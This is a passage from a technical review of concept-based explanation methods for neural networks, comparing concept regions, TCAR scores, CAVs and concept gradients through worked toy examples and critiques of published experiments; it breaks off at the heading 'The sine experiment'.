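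Far from the examples, every kernel term is close to zero, so the offset determines the classification. In the one-dimensional example without a cap, the nearest example to a representation at 14 is the negative at 10, but the offset of 1.2 puts that representation and everything beyond it in the concept region. Region membership is therefore little evidence of the concept when an input is unlike anything in the concept set.

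### Choosing the kernel and the examples

Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend fitting several kernels and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on held-out examples. For a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they found that the Gaussian kernel was the most accurate on held-out examples. The Matérn kernel classified every training example correctly but did worse on the held-out ones.

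They also varied the size of the concept set on MNIST. Accuracy stopped improving at about 200 positive and 200 negative examples, and they used that number in their main experiments. For other networks, they advise adding examples until accuracy levels off.

Tuning the kernel classifier made little or no difference to its accuracy in the one case the paper reports. For the bird attributes in CUB, the search covered the kernel type, kernel width and error penalty. It used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next settings based on the results of earlier trials. At the last hidden layer of an Inception-v3 image classifier, accuracy averaged about 93% with both the tuned settings and scikit-learn's defaults.

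Regions vary with the choice of negatives, as CAVs do. Wenkmann and Garreau refitted both on different random negatives and found that the variance of a region's classifier, measured in the feature space, falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The variance of CAVs falls at the same rate, so regions don't seem to need a different number of random examples. In some layers of a network trained on census data, though, the fitted variance curves for regions levelled off well above zero.

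### Invariance under distance-preserving maps

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that region-based explanations stay the same when an isometry (a distance-preserving map) transforms the representation space. Let τ be such a map, for example a rotation. Replacing the encoder e with τ ∘ e and the head l with l ∘ τ⁻¹ gives a network with the same outputs, because the new head undoes the map. It seems reasonable to want the same explanation for both networks.

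The proof relies on the kernel being radial, meaning that it depends only on distance. The map preserves distances, so the kernel values and the density stay the same. Training a support vector classifier uses the examples only through their kernel values, so the weights and offset also stay the same, and each input remains on its side of the boundary.

A linear support vector classifier with an offset is invariant to isometries, even though its kernel, h · h′, is not radial and changes value when the origin shifts. A Euclidean isometry moves h to Rh + t, where R is a rotation or reflection and t is a shift. If the best hyperplane was w · h + b = 0, the hyperplane with normal Rw and offset b − Rw · t gives every example the same value as before. It also has the same margin, so it is the best one in the new space. Schölkopf notes more generally that the widest margin doesn't depend on where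 the origin is, and that support vector machines are really distance-based methods.

An isometry also leaves the sensitivities of a CAV unchanged. The same R transforms both the gradient of the class output and the CAV, which preserves their dot product and therefore the TCAV score. Invariance under isometries is a good property, but it gives no reason to prefer regions to CAVs.

The guarantee for regions also assumes that γ is fixed. By default, recent versions of scikit-learn set γ to 1/(dv), where d is the number of dimensions and v is the variance of all the numbers in the training representations. Adding 10 to h₁ for each of the four animals preserves the distances between them, but it raises v from 1 to 26, so γ falls from 1/2 to 1/52. The default classifier is therefore not strictly invariant to such shifts.

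Many other changes to a network keep its outputs the same but alter distances between activations. For example, one could divide h₁ by ten and have the head multiply it by ten. With γ = 1, the density at the tiger would fall from 0.48 to 0.02, because the tiger would be very close to the unstriped cow. Linear separability is preserved under this change, as under any invertible linear map, although the CAV's direction may change.

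### The accuracy experiment

The main evidence for regions is a comparison of concept classifiers in three networks. Two are small convolutional networks, one for digits and one for heartbeats, and the third is an Inception-v3 fine-tuned on the CUB bird dataset.

| Data | Network's task | Concepts | Units in last hidden layer | Capacity of a hyperplane, 2(d + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Name the digit | 4 shapes, such as "loop" | 5 | 12 |
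| ECG | Normal or abnormal heartbeat | 4 categories of abnormal beat | 32 | 66 |
| CUB | Name the bird species | 112 attributes, such as wing colour | 2,048 | 4,098 |

*Set-up of the experiment by Crabbé and van der Schaar. The capacity, which follows from Cover's theorem, is the number of points at which a hyperplane can separate half of all possible labellings.*

For each concept and each of several layers, Crabbé and van der Schaar drew 200 positive and 200 negative examples from the network's training data. They fitted a linear CAV classifier and a support vector classifier with a Gaussian kernel, then measured the accuracy of both on a balanced set of 100 test examples. On MNIST and ECG, they repeated this ten times with new examples.

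The kernel classifier was substantially more accurate than the linear one overall, and it was more accurate for every concept on MNIST and ECG. Its lead was widest in the last layers, and its accuracy tended to rise with depth. In two middle layers of the Inception network, neither classifier was much use for some concepts. Some classifiers there did no better than chance in a permutation test, which compares a classifier's accuracy with the accuracy the same method reaches on shuffled labels.

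The kernel classifier's lead over the linear one was smaller in a second bird network, a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CUB. At the last hidden layer, the kernel classifier averaged 89% and the linear one 87%, each with an uncertainty of one percentage point.

High concept accuracy is stronger evidence that a layer encodes more than its class labels require on the ECG dataset than on MNIST or CUB. On MNIST, whether an image counts as having a loop depends only on its digit, and on CUB, after the majority vote, a bird's attributes depend only on its species. A network that groups its inputs by class therefore already captures most of the information needed to identify these concepts. The ECG concepts include kinds of abnormal beat, which are finer than the classes because the network is trained only to tell normal beats from abnormal ones.

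### Does the width of the layer explain the gap?

Crabbé and van der Schaar use Cover's theorem to explain the growing lead. They argue that later layers have fewer dimensions, and that once the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of examples, a hyperplane often can't separate the concept, while a curved boundary still can.

The explanation fits the small MNIST and ECG networks, where 400 training examples far exceed the capacity of a hyperplane in the last hidden layer. But the theorem may overstate the difficulty on MNIST. If each digit forms one tight cluster, the hyperplane only has to separate ten clusters, and in five dimensions it can do that for 75% of the possible labellings. We would then expect it to fail for about one of the four concepts, yet the kernel classifier was more accurate than the hyperplane for all four.

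The explanation doesn't fit CUB, where 400 examples in 2,048 dimensions should be separable however they are labeled. The theorem could account for the gap only if the representations lay close to a flat space of far fewer dimensions. Crabbé and van der Schaar do not check whether they do.

For the 148 perfectly separable concepts mentioned earlier, *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) fitted linear classifiers in a late layer of a ResNet-50, using 50 positive and 50 negative images per concept. Accuracy on new images averaged only 81%. Many hyperplanes can separate the training images, and the one a user gets depends on the fitting method. The gap on CUB could therefore arise because one classifier generalises better than the other. A kernel classifier can easily do well on CUB, because a new photograph of a crow probably lies near the crows in the training set,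 and all crows have the same labels.

Part of the gap may also come from how Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted the linear classifier. They used stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the hyperplane in small steps after each example and may stop before reaching the best one. They fitted the kernel classifier with a solver designed to find the optimum of its training problem. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, the original TCAV software also defaults to stochastic gradient descent, so the baseline fairly represents how people compute CAVs. But the comparison changes both the fitting method and the shape of the boundary, so a support vector classifier with a linear kernel would have been a better control.

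Crabbé and van der Schaar did use that classifier on a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer. It recognised five tumour grades from a layer of 100 units, with 90% to 100% accuracy on held-out patients. A flat boundary was evidently good enough there, but the task may have been easy because doctors compute the grades from two scores that the network receives as inputs.

The explanation based on width would be simple to test. Crabbé's published code for the MNIST network takes the size of the representation as a setting, and the usage example sets it to 42 instead of 5. If narrow layers cause the linear classifier's disadvantage, that disadvantage should shrink as the representation gets larger.

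### Independent comparisons

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) come close to running the missing control in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*. They trained a ResNet-50V2 to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as "kitchen" and "highway", and fitted support vector machines with linear and nonlinear kernels to the activations of its 64-unit dense layer. They took their concepts from three automatic methods for naming what a neuron responds to, collected up to 200 images per concept from a web search, and held out a fifth of the data for testing.

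| Source of the concepts | Number of concepts | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Induction (logical reasoning over a Wikipedia hierarchy) | 69 | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| CLIP-Dissect (an image–text model) | 22 | 91.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4 (a language model) | 21 | 87.6% | 88.9% |

*Mean accuracy on held-out images, from Dalal and colleagues.*

The nonlinear kernel gained between 0 and 1.3 percentage points over the linear classifier. A hyperplane in 64 dimensions has a capacity of only 130 points, so the argument from Cover's theorem would lead us to expect the linear classifier to do poorly in this layer. The choice of concepts probably helped the linear classifier, because each concept was a guess at what makes one neuron in the layer respond, and a concept that a single neuron detects is linear by construction.

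In *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval*, Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024) chose concepts without looking at the network, taking them from WordNet and Wikidata. These two databases record how concepts are related, for example that an apple is a fruit. A user who enters "house" first picks the building rather than the television series or the style of music, and can then switch to a broader concept, such as "building", or a narrower one, such as "cottage". The software collects images linked to the chosen entry and its subclasses from Wikimedia Commons, or sentences from Wikipedia. The negatives are random images or sentences.

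Tětková and colleagues tested CAVs and regions on two image transformers and two language transformers, using Crabbé and van der Schaar's code, including the linear classifier fitted by stochastic gradient descent. They usually used 200 positive and 200 negative examples and held out a fifth of them. The two methods gave very similar results. Accuracy was lower in the early layers. It rose with the size of the concept set up to 1,000 examples, the most they tried, so the plateau at 200 on MNIST is not a general rule. Every layer of these transformers has the same width, so a narrowing representation could not have put the CAVs at a disadvantage in the later layers.

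In the later layers, the two classifiers agreed on more than 80% of the examples. Tětková and colleagues call this high agreement and take it as evidence that choosing between CAVs and regions matters little. But two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated, and the accuracies in those layers were between 80% and 90%. This level of agreement shows that the methods are about equally accurate, but not whether they make the same mistakes.

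Region classifiers did better than CAV classifiers in a test with broad concepts. Tětková and colleagues fitted both kinds of classifier for "sport", "fruit" and "motor vehicle", then gave them examples of narrower concepts, such as gymnastics, berries and minivans. In the later layers, the region classifiers often assigned these examples to the right broad concept. The CAV classifiers' results varied greatly from one layer to the next, although the CAVs of related concepts pointed in similar directions. The offset b may therefore be causing the instability, which could again be due to the fitting method. The result would also follow from concept smoothness if a concept's examples form several clusters. "Sport" was the broadest of the three, with the most branches in WordNet, and its narrower concepts matched it least well.

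## Scores and saliency maps computed from concept regions

A curved concept region has no single normal vector, so users can't compute a TCAV score from it in the usual way. Crabbé and van der Schaar instead score a class by counting how many of its examples fall inside the region. For a single input, they compute a saliency map using the concept density, which is the average closeness to the positive examples minus the average closeness to the negative ones.

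### The TCAR score

The TCAR score is the share of a class's examples that the concept classifier places inside the concept region after the encoder has processed them. If 45 of 50 crow photographs land in the region for "black wings", the score is 0.9. In the four-animal example, the region for "stripes" contains the tiger and the zebra, so the score is 1 for tigers and zebras and 0 for lions and cows. The CAV proportional to (1, 1) gave a TCAV score of 1 for tigers but 0 for zebras.

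A second version of the score compares two concepts by dividing the number of examples in both regions by the number in at least one, a ratio known as the Jaccard index. On MNIST, "loop" and "curvature" overlapped, as expected from their labels. Crabbé and van der Schaar label the digits 0, 2, 6, 8 and 9 as having a loop, and those five plus 3 and 5 as having curvature. With equal numbers of each digit, two perfect classifiers would give an index of 5/7.

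The index is symmetric, so it cannot show that every digit with a loop is curved while some curved digits have no loop. It also depends on how common the concepts are. Two unrelated concepts that each appear in 90% of the examples have an index of 0.82, so a high value is not enough to show that the network associates them.

Both TCAR and TCAV scores change when the user draws new random negatives. Wenkmann and Garreau measured the variance of each score as the number of random examples grew. In one layer of a ResNet-50 image classifier, the variance of TCAR scores fell towards zero, while that of TCAV scores levelled off at about 0.001. According to their fitted curves, though, TCAR scores varied less than TCAV scores only with more than about 115 random examples.

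The difference was larger in their network trained on census data, where the variance levelled off at 0.05 to 0.10 for TCAV scores from linear support vector machines and at 0.005 or less for TCAR scores. A variance of 0.05 means a standard deviation of 0.22, which is enough to turn a score of 0.7 into 0.5. TCAV scores probably vary more because the signs TCAV counts flip easily, whereas a TCAR score changes only when examples cross the region's boundary. However, regions take longer to compute than CAVs. The time grows with the square of the number of random examples for regions, but linearly for CAVs.

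### Agreement with human labels

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared the two scores by computing both for every class-concept pair, using the last hidden layer and the whole test set. They then correlated each score with the true share, the proportion of the class's examples that show the concept according to human labels.

| Data | Class–concept pairs | TCAR and true share | TCAV and true share |
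|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| ECG | 8 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CUB | 22,400 | 0.86 | 0.52 |

*Pearson correlations from Crabbé and van der Schaar. The number of pairs is the number of classes times the number of concepts.*

Some of the TCAV scores look clearly wrong by this standard. They linked American crows with yellow wings and did not link the digit 2 with curvature. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that TCAR scores reflect the association between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV scores, and that the networks learned the concepts as intended even though the TCAV scores suggest otherwise.

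But if the concept classifier is accurate, the TCAR score will match the true share almost by construction. The true share is the fraction of examples that people labelled with the concept, and the TCAR score is the fraction that a classifier trained on such labels assigns to it, so the two can differ only where the classifier makes mistakes.

The classifier's mistakes can lower the correlation only if they are more common in some classes than in others. Suppose the classifier is right about 70% of the examples that show the concept and 70% of those that don't, in every class. If s is the true share of a class's examples that show the concept, the TCAR score is 0.7s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.4s. The score increases linearly with s, so the correlation is 1 even though the classifier is wrong about 30% of the examples.

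The CUB result is also about what one would expect from accuracy alone. After the majority vote, every true share is 0 or 1, and the concept classifiers were about 93% accurate. If they were equally accurate on positive and negative examples, and a fifth of the pairs are positive, the correlation must lie between 0.80, if the mistakes affect whole species, and 1, if they are spread evenly. The reported 0.86 is within that range.

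For ECG, even ideal TCAV scores could have a correlation well below 1 with the true shares. Ideally, each of the four kinds of abnormal beat should raise the "abnormal" output and lower the "normal" one, giving TCAV scores of 1 and 0. But each abnormal beat is of only one kind, so each kind's true share of the abnormal class is smaller than 1. If the four kinds made up 40%, 40%, 15% and 5% of abnormal beats, the correlation would be 0.75. The reported 0.74 is therefore not evidence that TCAV failed.

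The comparison shows that the last hidden layer retains information about these concepts, including how rare some kinds of abnormal beat are. But a user can find out how many crows have black wings by counting the labels, without a network. TCAR scores are more informative when they differ from the true share, since a large gap suggests that the layer has lost information about the concept or that the classifier has failed to detect it.

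### The missing head

The TCAR score depends on the encoder, the region and the examples of a class, but not on the head. Suppose we replace the head of the four-animal network with one that gives the same output, "cow", for every picture. The TCAR score of tigers for "stripes" is still 1, because the tigers' representations have not changed. The TCAV score drops to 0, because the gradient of a constant output is zero. If the user groups examples by predicted class instead of true class, the head does affect the TCAR score, but only by determining which examples are counted.

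TCAR therefore measures only the presence of a concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar's proof of invariance relies on their explanations using only the density and the concept classifier. In their later paper *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023), they treat a concept-based explanation as a list of zeros and ones that records which concepts are present in an input.

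The true share is also the wrong standard for a measure of influence. A high TCAV score for yellow wings and crows means that a small step along the "yellow wings" vector raises the crow output. That could be a real quirk of the network or the result of a poor CAV. We cannot tell which by counting yellow-winged crows; we would have to change the wings in the photographs and see how the output changes. The caption experiment by Kim and colleagues was closer to the right kind of test because it compared TCAV with how much each network relied on the captions.

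In realistic networks too, a concept can be present without influencing the output. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify skin lesions on images that lacked a microscope-lens artifact. They then added the artifact to some of the melanoma images used to audit the network. The network could not have learned to rely on the artifact, although an unfamiliar object might still shift its output by accident.

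As the correlation between the artifact and melanoma in the audit images rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the importance that a linear probe assigned to the artifact rose to 12% of the total for all concepts and classes. ICON, which estimates how much of a layer's variance each concept explains after accounting for the others, assigned the artifact less than 1% in the last two layers. ICON detected the artifact in the early layers, but the network filtered it out later.

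Rane and colleagues didn't test concept regions, but TCAR scores should have the same weakness. If 90% of the melanoma images contain the artifact and a region classifier can detect it in some layer, the TCAR score there will be about 0.9 whether or not the network uses the artifact. Two kinds of CAV-based score also flagged the artifact, so even a method designed to measure influence can fail to measure it.

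The same caution applies to the robustness tests by Crabbé and van der Schaar. They changed each pixel in MNIST images by less than 0.1, choosing the changes to shift the network's prediction as much as possible. With every test image altered, the correlation between TCAR scores and true shares was still 0.90, down from 0.99. On CUB, pasting the birds onto random backgrounds lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.82.

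This is good evidence that the concept classifiers tolerate such changes, but it would be a mixed result for a measure of influence. If the altered pixels changed many of the network's answers but barely changed the TCAR scores, the scores would not reflect the change in the network's behaviour.

### The density gradient as a local concept vector

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* argues that any concept-based method should quantify how much a concept affects the classification, and that concept regions don't. It also objects that regions can only be used to verify concepts the user has already chosen, though TCAV has the same limitation.

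Crabbé and van der Schaar have a reply to the first objection in an appendix. The gradient of the concept density, ∇ρ(h), points in the direction in which the density rises fastest, so it can serve as a local concept vector. With a Gaussian kernel, it is

∇ρ(h) = (2γ/N) [Σ κ(h, pᵢ)(pᵢ − h) − Σ κ(h, nᵢ)(nᵢ − h)].

Each positive example pulls the vector towards itself and each negative example pushes it away, with nearby examples having the most influence. With a linear kernel, the gradient at every point is the difference between the group means, which is an ordinary CAV.

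The user can then replace v with this gradient in the formula for sensitivity:

S_k(x) = ∇ρ(h) · ∇l_k(h).

The calculation again uses the head, through the gradient of the class output. Concept gradients work similarly but scale the result differently.

In the four-animal example with γ = 1, this sensitivity gives the results that the single CAV could not. The density gradient is about (0.036, 0.036) at the tiger and (−0.036, −0.036) at the zebra. The gradients of their class outputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the sensitivity is 0.072 in both cases. Stripes therefore raise the tiger output for tigers and the zebra output for zebras. For lions, the sensitivity of the lion output is −0.072, so stripes lower that output.

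However, a small change in the input can flip the sign of the sensitivity. The density near the tiger peaks at about (1.03, 1.03) and falls beyond that point. A tiger at (1.1, 1.1) has a density gradient that points back towards the peak, and its sensitivity is −0.14. If the tigers are scattered evenly around (1, 1), a little under half of them may have negative sensitivities, and a score that counts positive signs will be close to 0.5. A user would conclude that stripes have no consistent effect. This happens because the density measures how close an input is to typical examples, not how strongly it shows the concept.

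The logarithm of the ratio of closeness to the positives to closeness to the negatives uses the same kernel values and would avoid this problem here. Its gradient is about (2, 2) at both (1, 1) and (1.1, 1.1), so both tigers have positive sensitivities. The choice of concept function can therefore change the sign of a sensitivity, even when both functions define the same region.

Neither Crabbé and van der Schaar's main experiments nor the experiments listed in Crabbé's published code evaluate the density-gradient sensitivity. The reply shows that regions can be used to estimate influence, but there is no evidence yet that the estimates are accurate.

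Another of their experiments compares the density with a quantity the network uses to compute its output. They trained a self-explaining neural network on MNIST. This kind of network discovers its own concepts and computes its output as a weighted sum of them, with weights that depend on the image. For three of the five discovered concepts, the weight correlated with the density of a human concept (0.71 for "vertical line", 0.71 for "horizontal line" and 0.57 for "loop"). The other two had no close match. These correlations link the density to the output only loosely, since the weight and the density may both simply vary with the digit.

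### Saliency maps from the density

Crabbé and van der Schaar produce a saliency map for a concept by applying an ordinary saliency method to the density ρ(e(x)) instead of the class output. Most of their experiments use Integrated Gradients, which moves in small steps from an uninformative baseline input to the real one. At each step, it multiplies the change in each pixel by the gradient at that pixel and adds up the results. The baseline is a black image for MNIST, a flat signal for ECG and a heavily blurred copy of the photograph for CUB.

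The support vector classifier won't work here because its output is either 0 or 1, so its gradient is undefined at the boundary and zero everywhere else. Crabbé and van der Schaar first tried a density that included only the support vectors, but the importance scores often vanished. They suggest this happened because a Gaussian kernel falls off quickly. With γ = 1, closeness is 0.37 at a distance of 1 but only 0.0001 at a distance of 3, so the density and its gradient are almost zero for an input far from every support vector.

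Using all the examples makes it more likely that at least one is nearby. It also takes longer, so Crabbé and van der Schaar used only 250 positive and 250 negative examples and stored their representations. They tuned γ over 1,000 trials so that the sign of the density accurately separated the positives from the negatives. The TCAR scores come from a support vector classifier with its own settings, so a map and a TCAR score can be inconsistent about whether an image shows the concept.

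The maps satisfy completeness if the underlying saliency method does. With Integrated Gradients, the pixel scores add up to the density of the input minus the density of the baseline. If those densities are 0.4 and −0.1, the scores add up to 0.5. Pixels with positive scores raise the density, and pixels with negative scores lower it. Scores can satisfy completeness and still highlight the wrong pixels. The maps also leave out the head, so they show which pixels make an image resemble the positive examples rather than which pixels affect the prediction through the concept.

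Crabbé and van der Schaar test the concept maps by correlating their scores with those of ordinary saliency maps for the network's prediction, and with each other. Correlations with the ordinary maps were below 0.25 in absolute value. Most pairs of concept maps also had little or no correlation. The exceptions included "loop" and "curvature" (0.71) and striped and solid back patterns in birds (−0.86). They take this as evidence that the maps are specific to each concept and capture meaningful associations.

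The low correlations show that the maps are not all copies of the ordinary one, but random maps would also have low correlations with it. The high correlations could come from the concept sets. All the digits with loops also count as curved, so the two concepts share many positive examples and have similar densities. For striped and solid backs, the positives of one concept are negatives of the other. If the positive and negative sets were exactly swapped, one density would be the negative of the other and the maps would have a correlation of −1, whichever pixels they highlighted.

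A more direct test is whether the maps highlight the part of the image that shows the concept. Some of the maps for birds' breast colour highlighted pixels outside the breast. This may be partly due to the CUB labels, since a classifier can predict them well by recognising the species. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest training concept classifiers on images in which the relevant part is marked.

### The prostate cancer case

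Crabbé and van der Schaar test whether their prostate cancer network has learned an established medical concept. The data cover 171,942 men in the United States whose prostate cancer had not spread at diagnosis. The network receives each patient's age, a blood test result, the tumour stage and two Gleason scores, which describe how abnormal the tumour tissue looks. It predicts whether the patient will die of the cancer.

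The concepts are the five grades that doctors use to estimate how likely the cancer is to spread. The network never receives the grade itself, which depends only on the two Gleason scores. Grade 1 is a total of 6 or less, grade 2 is 3 + 4, grade 3 is 4 + 3, grade 4 is a total of 8, and grade 5 is a total of 9 or more.

For each grade, Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted a classifier to the last hidden layer using 250 positive and 250 negative patients. These classifiers had the 90% to 100% accuracy mentioned earlier. The TCAR scores associated higher grades with death, and the saliency scores ranked the Gleason scores as the most important inputs overall. They concluded that the network had implicitly discovered the grading system.

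The classifiers used a linear kernel, so the case does not support curved regions. The claim of discovery is also stronger than the evidence, because a classifier may be able to recover the grades from a layer that merely preserves the Gleason scores. Fitting the same classifiers to an untrained network with the same architecture would show how much the training contributed. The TCAR scores do not settle the matter either, because they leave out the network's head. If the layer preserved the grades and patients with higher grades died more often, the scores would link higher grades with death even if the network's predictions did not depend on the grades.

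## Concept gradients: sensitivity through a nonlinear concept predictor

Unlike a TCAR score, the concept gradient (CG) takes the network's head into account. It estimates how much a class output changes per unit change in the concept, using the gradients of the class output and of a concept function q, which is usually a neural network trained on concept labels. The method first appeared in a 2022 preprint. In the revised version, *Concept Gradients* (Bai, Yeh and colleagues, 2023), CG still outperforms CAVs but scores much lower than in the preprint.

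### From the chain rule to the smallest change

Suppose a layer has a single unit, so that h is just a number. If a small increase in h raises the class output at a rate of 6 and the concept at a rate of 2, the output rises by 3 for each unit of the concept. This is the chain rule:

dl_k/dq = (dl_k/dh) / (dq/dh),

which holds wherever dq/dh is not zero.

With many units, there are many ways to change h that raise the concept by the same amount, and they can have different effects on the output. Bai and colleagues describe each of these ways as a local inverse of q. A local inverse is a smooth function r that turns a concept value c into a representation with that value, so q(r(c)) = c near the point of interest. Differentiating both sides gives

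∇q(h) · r′(c) = 1.

Their theorem follows from this. The change in h per unit of the concept must have the form

r′(c) = ∇q(h)/‖∇q(h)‖² + u,

where u is any vector at right angles to ∇q(h). The first term raises the concept by one unit, and u alters the representation without altering the concept, at least for small changes.

Bai and colleagues set u to zero, which gives the smallest change in h that raises the concept by one unit. What remains is the pseudo-inverse of q's gradient, a generalisation of the ordinary inverse to vectors and matrices that do not have one. Its dot product with the gradient of the class output is the concept gradient:

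CG_k(h) = ∇q(h) · ∇l_k(h) / ‖∇q(h)‖².

With one unit, this is 2 × 6 / 2² = 3, as before.

If the output depends on h only through the concept, the two gradients are parallel, so u contributes nothing to the dot product and CG is the derivative of the output with respect to the concept. Otherwise, CG depends on u. Bai and colleagues give an example in which h₁ is colour, h₂ is shape, the concept is colour, and the output is h₁ − h₂. The smallest change leaves shape fixed and gives a score of 1. If shape also changed by an amount a for each unit of colour, the score would be 1 − a. They argue that 1 is the right score because the user wants to know the effect of colour with everything else held fixed.

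The argument works when everything else is orthogonal to the gradient of q, as shape is here, but this isn't guaranteed in hidden layers. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that the weights of a linear classifier, which are also its gradient, can point away from the direction in which the concept changes the representation. A classifier trained for accuracy uses some of its weights to cancel out unrelated signals, which the paper calls distractors.

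For example, let h₁ be the concept plus the lighting, and h₂ the lighting alone. The function q(h) = h₁ − h₂ recovers the concept exactly. Raising only the concept by one unit moves h by (1, 0). But the smallest change to h that raises q by one unit is (½, −½), which also dims the lighting. If the class output is h₂, the concept has no effect on it, yet CG is −½.

Pahde and colleagues measured this problem with concepts they could add to an image or remove from it, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion, so they could compute the true change in the representation for each image. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, on three datasets, the difference between the group means was closer to the true change than the weights of a support vector machine were, even though the support vector machine separated the groups better. They tested only linear classifiers, but a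 nonlinear q is also trained for accuracy, so its gradient probably has the same weakness.

### Linear concepts and the four animals

If q is linear, with q(h) = w · h + b, its gradient is w at every point and CG equals w · ∇l_k(h)/‖w‖². The CAV is v = w/‖w‖, so the CAV sensitivity is S_k = w · ∇l_k(h)/‖w‖. CG is therefore S_k/‖w‖, which has the same sign as S_k. For a whole class, Bai and colleagues use the share of examples with a positive CG, which equals the TCAV score when q is linear.

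For the four animals, the nonlinear concept function q(h) = h₁h₂ has the gradient (h₂, h₁). The tiger output, h₁ + h₂, has the gradient (1, 1), so

CG = (h₁ + h₂)/(h₁² + h₂²).

| Animal | h | Gradient of q | CG for the tiger output | CG for the animal's own output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | −1 | 1 |
| Lion | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |
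| Cow | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | −1 |

The sign for the tiger output changes between the tiger and the zebra because the step that makes the input "more striped" is different at each. At the tiger, the product h₁h₂ rises fastest when both coordinates increase, which also raises the tiger output. At the zebra, both coordinates are negative, so the product rises when they become more negative, and the tiger output falls. At the lion, the step lowers h₁ and raises h₂ by equal amounts, and the two effects on the tiger output cancel. The signs in the last column match those from the density gradient.

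At the origin, the gradient of q is zero and the formula becomes 0/0. By convention the pseudo-inverse of a zero vector is zero, which would make the score zero there, but CG is 10 at (0.1, 0.1), 100 at (0.01, 0.01) and −100 at (−0.01, −0.01). The same thing can happen wherever q is nearly flat, so a few inputs can dominate a class average. Counting positive signs avoids this but discards the size of the effect, which is the main thing CG adds to a CAV when the concept is linear.

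### Scale and units

Dividing by the squared length of the gradient, rather than its length, can change which concept looks more important. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ outputs 0.1x₁ + x₂. The concepts are the inputs themselves, so the second matters ten times as much as the first. The hidden layer stores x₁/100 as h₁ and x₂ as h₂, and the next layer undoes the scaling.

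In terms of the hidden layer, the output is 10h₁ + h₂ and the first concept is 100h₁. The CAV sensitivities are 10 for the first concept and 1 for the second, which ranks them in the wrong order. The concept gradients are 1,000/100² = 0.1 and 1, which are correct.

CG is correct here because each concept depends on only one coordinate. When a concept mixes coordinates, rescaling one of them changes the score. In the lighting example, storing h₂ at a tenth of its size changes CG from −0.50 to −0.99, and storing it at ten times its size changes CG to −0.01, although the network's output stays the same. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that CG depends on the representation and leave a method without this dependence to future work.

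A yes-or-no concept also has no natural unit, so the size of CG depends on whether q returns a logit or a probability. The difference is large when the classifier is confident, because the probability then changes little as the logit changes. At a probability of 0.99, the probability changes at a rate of 0.0099 per unit of logit, so CG is about 101 times as large with a probability as with a logit. This matters whenever a user ranks concepts by the size of their scores.

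### Joint and separate scores

Concepts often overlap, so a user has to decide whether to score them together or one at a time. For a joint score, q returns a list of concept values and its gradient becomes a matrix. If the concepts' gradients are linearly independent, the pseudo-inverse of this matrix gives the smallest change in h that raises each concept by one unit while holding the others fixed. Scoring a concept separately lets the others change.

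Bai and colleagues show how much the answers can differ. In their example, the output is h₁ + h₂, the first concept is h₁ and the second concept is h₁ + 0.1h₂.

| Concept | Gradient | Separate score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | −9 |
| h₁ + 0.1h₂ | (1, 0.1) | 1.1/1.01 ≈ 1.09 | 10 |

Both versions of the paper mistakenly give the second concept's separate score as 1.01, which is the denominator of the fraction. The error does not affect the paper's argument.

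The joint scores correctly measure how the output changes when one concept changes and the other is held fixed, since −9 × h₁ + 10 × (h₁ + 0.1h₂) equals h₁ + h₂. Raising the first concept by one unit without changing the second requires h₂ to fall by 10, so the output falls by 9. The same effect occurs in regression, where a coefficient can change sign once the analyst controls for a closely related variable. When two concepts are nearly the same, the joint scores become large and opposite in sign, and a small error in either gradient can change them greatly.

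The birds have 112 overlapping attributes, so it is hard to imagine raising one while holding the other 111 fixed. Bai and colleagues recommend scoring each attribute separately because separate scores agree better with human labels.

### Training the concept function

If the user has only a concept set, q has to be learned. Bai and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the target network to predict concepts instead of classes. They freeze the layers up to the point where they compute CG, so q and the target network share the encoder e. They train only the later layers, which correspond to the head.

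To choose the layer, they first fine-tune only the last layer and measure q's accuracy on held-out examples. They then unfreeze the layer before it, train again, and continue backwards until accuracy stops improving. This should find the latest layer that still contains all the available information about the concept.

Their reason for not going back further is that an early layer may contain the same information in several forms, and q may then rely on a different form than the head does. Suppose h₁ and h₂ both equal the amount of stripes in the picture, and the class output is h₁. Three concept functions, h₁, h₂ and the average of the two, all predict stripes perfectly, so accuracy cannot distinguish between them. CG is 1 for the first and the average, but 0 for the second, which depends only on the copy that the head does not use.

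An experiment by Bai and colleagues supports this concern. They trained q five times on bird attributes with different random seeds, and its gradients varied more between runs when fine-tuning started from an earlier layer.

The evidence for the stopping rule is mixed. In the preprint, CG agreed best with human labels at the layer where q's accuracy levelled off, in all three networks tested. In the published version, Bai and colleagues report that agreement peaked at the penultimate layer, and that fine-tuning more layers could improve accuracy without improving the scores. For CAVs, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues similarly recommend checking directly how well the vectors align with the concept when choosing a layer, instead of relying on classification accuracy. Their TCAV scores depended heavily on the layer, probably because some vectors were poorly aligned rather than because the concept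 was hard to separate.

### The sine experiment

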